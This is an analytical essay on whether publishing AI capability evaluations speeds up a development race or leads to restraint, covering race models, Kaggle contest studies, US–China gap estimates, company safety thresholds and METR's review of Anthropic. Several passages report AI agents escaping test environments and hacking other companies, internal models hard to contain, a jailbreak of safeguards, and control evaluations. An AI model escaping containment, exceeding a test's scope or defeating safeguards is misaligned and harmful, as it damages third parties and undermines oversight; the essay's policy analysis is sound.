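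Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a related problem in which each firm decides when to stop development for good. If firms can see each other stop immediately, they never go past a certain level of technology. If they find out very slowly, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But transparency can backfire when firms only partly trust each other to act rationally. If each firm can quickly see the other stop, it loses little by waiting for the other to go first, so an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately can break down.

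These results concern information that a benchmark score for a released model barely provides. A firm that wants to match its rival's restraint needs to know how fast the rival is moving now, including with models it hasn't released. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic was about this kind of current progress.

### What a laggard does with the news

Research on innovation contests, in which an organiser offers a prize for solving a problem, helps explain when competitors respond to a rival's lead by working harder. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who have to complete two stages, without knowing whether the first stage is possible. When the organiser announces that one competitor has completed it, the other is encouraged to learn that it is possible, but also learns that it is now less likely to win the prize.

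Once the first stage is complete, feasibility is settled and only the lead matters. Let *V* be the final prize, *w* the monthly cost of full effort and *r* the monthly discount rate. A competitor working at full effort completes the first stage at a rate of *a* per month and the second at *b* per month. The leader continues if the prize is at least *w*/*b*. The laggard continues only if

*V* ≥ (*w*/*b*) × (1 + (2*b* + *r*)/*a*).

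Suppose full effort costs $10 million a month, the first stage takes four months on average, the second takes ten, and *r* is 1%. A $100 million prize is enough to keep the leader going, but the laggard needs $184 million. If the laggard could finish the first stage in one month on average, it would need only $121 million. News of a lead therefore discourages a laggard when the prize is modest and catching up is slow. Neither condition holds for leading AI companies, since they expect enormous rewards and several groups matched OpenAI's o1 within months.

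Failures also make competitors less confident that success is possible. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible and that, if so, it would take four months on average. After four months without success, its own failure lowers the estimate to about 27%. If it also knows that an equally active rival has failed, the estimate falls to about 12%. Bimpikis and colleagues found that, for this reason, hiding partial progress made it more likely that somebody would finish, whereas showing it made success come sooner if it came at all. By the same logic, publishing a test that every model fails could discourage work on a capability that developers aren't sure they can reach.

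Delaying evaluation results may not reduce competitors' effort. Bimpikis and colleagues found that a contest organiser often does better by keeping quiet at first and announcing progress later. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) reached a similar conclusion for an organiser who wants to maximise total effort. They found that this organiser should reveal successes immediately in the later phase. Their organiser can adjust the prizes to suit the announcements, which an evaluator can't do. Still, a safety evaluator who publishes after a fixed delay may encourage competitors to work harder.

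The effect of seeing rivals' effort also depends on the rules of the contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that, in its model, information about earlier efforts always increases total effort. Under common assumptions, five competitors who act in turn put in more total effort than 24 who act at the same time. Early competitors work harder to discourage later ones, and the later ones cut back by less than that increase.

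Some of the best evidence from real contests comes from Kaggle, the website that supplied the tasks for MLE-bench. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) analysed 57 large Kaggle competitions, all with public leaderboards, and used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the leaderboards. The leaderboards increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the strongest competitors. The effect was larger when submissions took a lot of work relative to the prize, and when strong competitors' scores varied so much that the lead changed often.

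Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 student competitions and randomly assigned half of them a leaderboard. Submissions and top scores were significantly higher in the competitions with a leaderboard. This result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the statistical model, although students in a small contest are very different from AI companies. The 21% increase in submissions came with a 1.7% better score. If AI development works similarly, even a large increase in effort might bring a capability forward only slightly.

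Other experiments found that showing competitors where they stand can reduce effort or affect competitors unevenly. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025) showed that in contests with a fixed end date, a public leaderboard can reduce both the expected number of attempts and the expected value of the winning attempt, and their laboratory results largely agreed. Kaggle contests also have deadlines, but AI development has no fixed end date, so both these results and the Kaggle results may be imperfect guides to it. *Relative feedback increases disparities in effort and performance in crowdsourcing contests* used data from Topcoder, a site for programming contests, and found that ranking people widened the gap between the best and worst performers. If AI companies react similarly, published rankings would speed up the leaders more than the followers.

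### How people behave when they fall behind

Contest studies measure effort and provide little evidence about safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play in pairs and choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

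The researchers predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. In analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after a rival had done so.

Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this finding is less certain. In the full analysis, the effect of race position was only just statistically significant after adjusting for players' first choices (*p* = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113).

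Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about publishing. Every player saw what the rival had done, so the experiment can't show how people behave without that information. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the result on imitation suggests that learning about rivals' precautions could matter as much to companies as learning about rivals' capabilities. An evaluator who publishes a model's high hacking score and describes the safeguards around it gives competitors a safer example to follow than one who publishes only the score.

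### Where AI stands in 2026

Applying the race models to AI requires an estimate of how far apart the competitors are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. In November 2025, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2025). It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated the lag behind the leading American models at about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

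Other comparisons give a different impression. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measured a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

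These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. If the best score on a set of tests rises by 9% a year, a model that is 6% behind is also eight months behind. Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a gap in percent can shrink while the gap in months stays the same. Readers who see only one kind of figure could conclude either that China is far behind or that it has almost caught up.

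In the race models, everyone knows the same true gap, but here each side can choose the estimate it prefers. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, and CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce. CAISI also compares publicly released models, so its estimate doesn't include any lead American companies have in models they use only internally.

Competition within the United States is much closer. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests within weeks, and the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index in November came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

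In the race models, the danger depends on how large the leader's gap is compared with the time it could save by dropping its precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that dropping all of them would save two months. An eight-month lead is four times that saving. In the 2013 model, even a leader with *e* = 1 chooses complete safety once its lead equals the possible saving, so an American company that believed CAISI would have no reason to drop precautions because of DeepSeek. A three-week lead over another American company is about a third of the saving, and the leader would choose a safety level of about 0.35. On these assumptions, publishing the gap between the countries should reduce the danger, while publishing the gap between American companies should increase it.

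Enmity probably also differs between these two races. *Racing to Ruin* quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. That fits a value of *e* below 1, since people who thought a rival's success was as bad as a disaster would care less about avoiding a disaster. Competing companies can also share a market, so a company that comes second can still make money. Enmity seems higher between the two governments. In 2025 the US Commerce Department described one of its evaluations of DeepSeek as a comparison of American and "adversary AI".

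Decisiveness is the hardest parameter to estimate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses almost the same formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but divides the leader's advantage by the level of technological uncertainty, so more uncertainty means a less decisive race. The lead among AI companies has changed several times without anyone winning the race, which suggests that decisiveness has been low so far. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and when developers know how extra investment turns into progress. Both conditions now fit AI fairly well. If a company that automates its research first can keep pulling away from the others, even a small lead could become decisive.

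In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues thought public knowledge of capabilities was beneficial at early, uncertain stages, and cited experts who believed transformative AI was decades away. Their reasoning gives less support to publishing in late 2026, at least for comparisons between the closest competitors, but it still supports publishing evidence that a feared rival is far behind.

### Whether anyone acted on the comparisons

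Governments have used published comparisons in arguments. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". He credited the president's policies and argued that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He used a wide gap to recommend American products, and his remarks don't directly imply either a faster or a slower race.

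*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, July 2026) reported that Chinese advances had intensified the pressure on American companies and left the US facing a major policy choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It also predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would make any later comparison of rivals less reliable.

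An eight-month lead is only a partial answer to that argument. It is long compared with a few weeks of extra testing, but a law that delayed American models by a year would use it all up. The same published figure can therefore reassure someone deciding whether to skip a test and worry someone deciding whether to support a long pause.

Governments can also try to slow their rival down through export controls and action against distillation, an option that the race models leave out. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, before any of these evaluations, so the comparisons didn't start the policy, though they may have helped to sustain it. Both governments also expressed concern about the risks of AI while the gap was closing, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

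There is no clear case of a developer moving up a launch or dropping a safety test because of one of these published comparisons. Such decisions are hard to observe, and a company would rarely admit to one. Companies also learn about rivals from products, customers and new employees, so even a visible reaction to a rival would be hard to trace to an evaluation. Recording companies' planned launch dates and safety tests before a rival's results came out would show whether the plans changed afterwards.

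## Do alarming results lead to restraint?

Publishing an evaluation can be worth some acceleration only if somebody acts on the result. The inequality in the case against publishing compares the harm from acceleration with *q* × *v*, where *q* is the chance that a result leads to precautions and *v* is the value of those precautions. If *q* is zero, even a day of acceleration is a net loss. But *q* doesn't have to be large. If precautions are worth as much as avoiding 20 months of acceleration, and publishing causes half a month, the expected benefit equals the harm when *q* is 2.5%.

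Precautions count towards *q* only if nobody would have taken them otherwise. A company that delays a release because it dislikes its own test results has acted on an evaluation, but it could have done so without telling anyone. Cases where outsiders learned a result and then changed what happened are better evidence for publishing.

### From a result to a pause

Several things have to go right for an evaluation to lead to restraint. Testers must get the model to show the capability, and the company must accept that its model has crossed a threshold. The company's safety framework must require a real precaution at that threshold, and the company must carry it out. If the precaution is a pause, rivals must not use the time to overtake it. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 33%.

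*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a way to stop rivals from overtaking a developer that pauses. A developer whose model fails a set of dangerous capability evaluations would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. The developers would then contain the model, work out why it failed, make it safer, and resume only when it met certain safety thresholds.

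The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure keeps developers to it. In another, developers sign an agreement to pause. In a third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Alaga and Schuett didn't say how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, which they called one of the hardest parts to define. They also left open which other models count as similar to it. Enforcement is weak by default, though companies could protect whistleblowers or let an auditor read documents and interview staff. Competitors who agree to stop work together may also break antitrust law. Having an auditor tell the other companies about an alarming result might reduce that risk.

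The scheme gives rivals less help than ordinary publication does, because developers stop publishing related research. But every developer still learns from the notice that the dangerous ability is achievable. A developer that ignores the agreement can then act on that knowledge while its competitors pause.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents didn't have to define "sufficiently", which made the statement easy to agree with. Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 proposal for common limits on training is more specific, but it too depends on competitors agreeing.

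### What companies did with hazard results

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Masnick, writing for the technology site Techdirt, placed the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but not magical. Even if Anthropic enjoyed the publicity, it gave up sales to everyone outside the selected group.

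In June, Anthropic offered the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted companies. The Trump administration soon put export controls on both models, and Anthropic shut off access to them on 12 June. According to Masnick, the trigger was a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards), and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. A jailbreak isn't a capability result, but this one was alarming because people already believed the model behind the safeguards was dangerous, in part due to Anthropic's earlier hazard results.

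OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra also led to the partial pause in August and the restricted release in September. The AI Security Institute's later tests on a hardened network supported the rating. So a model can reach the highest level in OpenAI's framework and still go on sale within four weeks.

These cases show that companies sometimes act on results. But most of the restraint limited who could use a model, and only OpenAI's pause affected development. A company can still use a restricted model to help build its successor. The companies also acted on results they already had in private. Publication may still have mattered, because a company with a published framework would be embarrassed if outsiders learned it had ignored a result, but that effect is hard to see from outside.

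The emphasis on access follows a change in how companies justify releases. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written soon after OpenAI's o1 came out, explains that companies used to point to their models' incompetence. If a model couldn't pass a biology quiz, it presumably couldn't help anyone build a weapon. Once models pass, companies have to argue instead that safeguards will prevent the harm a model could do, which requires a different kind of test. In a control evaluation, for instance, testers assume that the model is trying to defeat the safeguards and check whether it succeeds. A high hazard score therefore became a reason to add safeguards, although readers of the early frameworks might have expected it to be a reason to stop.

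The outcome then depends on whether the safeguards actually run. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't cover contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic had recognised the danger and chosen a precaution, but the precaution had a large gap for eleven months. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report.

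The same report revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to ship. We can't count this as restraint without knowing the reason. A company may shelve a model because it is dangerous, but also because it costs too much to run or a better one is nearly ready.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

The best-documented dispute over a threshold concerns AI research automation and began with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating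 it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research automation and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since February. Under the policy in force since July, Anthropic meets the research threshold if its pace of research doubles or if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can count a doubling that it has observed or one that it expects, but only if further acceleration is likely.

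A company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework at about the same time. But new wording can be stricter. The doubling route covers the kind of partial automation METR had complained about, and counting expected progress lets the threshold take effect earlier than counting only observed progress would. To judge a change, readers need to know whether the company's existing models would have crossed the old threshold, the new one or both.

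In August, Anthropic concluded that it hadn't met the threshold. It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come from causes other than AI, but it believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are consistent, since an early warning should come while the danger is still low. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

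The speedup of 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's private report is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and the uncertainty in METR's own estimate for October was far larger than that. Whether a company has crossed the threshold is therefore largely a matter of judgment, and under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic makes that judgment.

The review was also published late, sixteen weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it once made in over seven months.

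Cotra, writing for herself and without having seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. She also gave a reason to think that a doubling is a rather late warning. Progress comes from more computing power as well as from better methods, so for overall progress to double, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter about equally, so that

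rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power).

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guessed that AI was now multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. The estimate assumes for simplicity that the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, and a different assumption would change the figure a lot. If she is roughly right, though, a company reaches this "early" warning only after AI has transformed its research.

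### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On 4 December, White told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR.

The most consequential answer was in the documents Anthropic filed in order to sell shares. Zinner compared three versions.

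| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Both can be true because the determination covers the company's research as a whole, not just one model. Readers can't check the forecasts behind the determination because forecasts for future models were redacted from METR's assessment.

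METR's investigation may have influenced the determination, but it is much harder to argue that publishing the results did. The determination came five days after METR's publications, but Anthropic had warned on 2 November, before METR published anything, that it might soon meet the threshold. METR's staff had finished their work inside the company on 29 October, so Anthropic may well have known their conclusions when it gave that warning, and it also had its own data.

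Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans security research, systematic alignment assessments and tougher tests of its safeguards. None of these plans involves a pause. The policy sets out more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

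The company declared a threshold met on the basis of forecasts, when most researchers had recently thought it wasn't, and took on extra work as a result. This can be read as grounds for optimism, but its research went on. In the inequality, *v* depends on whether monitoring and security work would prevent much harm. If only a pause would prevent much harm, the result has so far changed very little.

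### Calls to slow down

Developers have also called for restraint. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had urged an industry-wide pause. They noted that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures measure research automation, though they come from company records rather than a test.

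On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect that slowing down alone would do harm or just make it lose. It can also call for a collective slowdown without giving up much until the others accept. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. He also read its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and noted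 the company's claim that it would lose to rivals without this.

If a company announced that it had slowed down or changed its priorities, outsiders would need data to confirm it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Anthropic had planned a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

In early December, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and White wrote that Anthropic had begun taking voluntary steps towards them. With a legal limit, no company would have to slow down while others subject to the same law did not.

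Staff at the companies seem more alarmed than their employers' plans suggest. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If either does, this will be a fairly clear case of test results leading to restraint, though again the results were private.

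### What moved governments

Governments have reacted more visibly to AI agents hacking companies than to evaluation scores. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking the two companies how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those plans also follow the companies' disclosures about escaped agents.

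The escapes are hard to classify as either evaluation results or incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, and would not have done so without the test. But the politicians were reacting to the damage to another company, and a high score on the same test would probably have drawn much less attention.

METR's assessment is the best example of a published evaluation that prompted outsiders to act. Within days, Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and within a month a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. In his second letter, Byrne wrote that Anthropic's refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. So far, these outsiders have sought information. Their requests could lead to precautions, but a month is too short to expect any.

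| Date (2026) | What happened first | What followed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview proved very good at hacking | Anthropic restricted access | Private test results |
| June | A jailbreak of a newly released model | Export controls, and Anthropic shut off two models | Failure of safeguards |
| August | Agents broke into other companies | 51 House Democrats demanded answers | Incident |
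| August–September | Astra neared, then reached, the "Critical" level | OpenAI paused some work and strengthened protections | Private test results |
| November | METR published its assessment of Anthropic | Calls for a subpoena and a parliamentary request | Published evaluation |

Voters may do more than evaluators to bring about new AI laws in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, after candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI hadn't decided many votes. If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, supporters of publishing evaluation results will be able to cite those quoted in the hearings as evidence that publishing helped. Evaluations could shape what such a law requires, for example by supplying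 its thresholds, even if the election explains why it passed.

### Publicity and getting used to it

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a stream of frightening results will produce restraint. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, he argues that such results are useful publicity for developers, and that audiences get used to seeing companies release models anyway. If a result shows serious present danger, he thinks evaluators should demand that the company stop. If it only shows where the technology is heading, he thinks dramatic reports about the current model are overblown. Those reports would also give people reason to dismiss the next warning, because sceptics will say that evaluators worried about o1 too and nothing happened.

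People also read the same result differently. Those already worried see that a model can scheme against its developers, while others see that testers set it up to scheme. Leicht adds that many evaluators share funders with the policy groups that want to make these tests compulsory, which gives opponents an easy criticism.

His claim that results had no tangible effect on releases was much easier to defend when o1 came out than after 2026, because Anthropic has since restricted one model and OpenAI has delayed and restricted parts of another. His argument about habituation has held up better. In April, Anthropic considered a model of Mythos's class too dangerous for the public, but by June it was offering the public one with safeguards. Either the safeguards had improved or people had got used to the danger, or both. We can't tell which from the dates alone, but the jailbreak in June is some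 evidence against relying on the first explanation.

A related charge is that companies treat thresholds as milestones to announce. This fits OpenAI fairly well, since it set a date for its AI research intern and publicly declared the goal met. It fits Anthropic's determination less well, because Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company disclosed it in an amendment to a long legal document, where it has to warn investors about risks. Some investors may have been pleased to read it, but a company seeking publicity would have been unlikely to put it there.

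The August risk report is also some evidence against the view that companies choose alarming results for their advertising value. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. The report disclosed a missing bioweapon filter, which can't help sell a product the way a strong hacking score can.

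Leicht wants evaluators to continue, but to end each evaluation with a recommendation, from no release to unrestricted release, and to make clear whether the result concerns the current model or the trend. METR's review of the August report did separate the current models from the trend, finding that the July models' risk was low but that the early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Recommendations would also make restraint easier to measure, because anyone could later count how often companies followed them.
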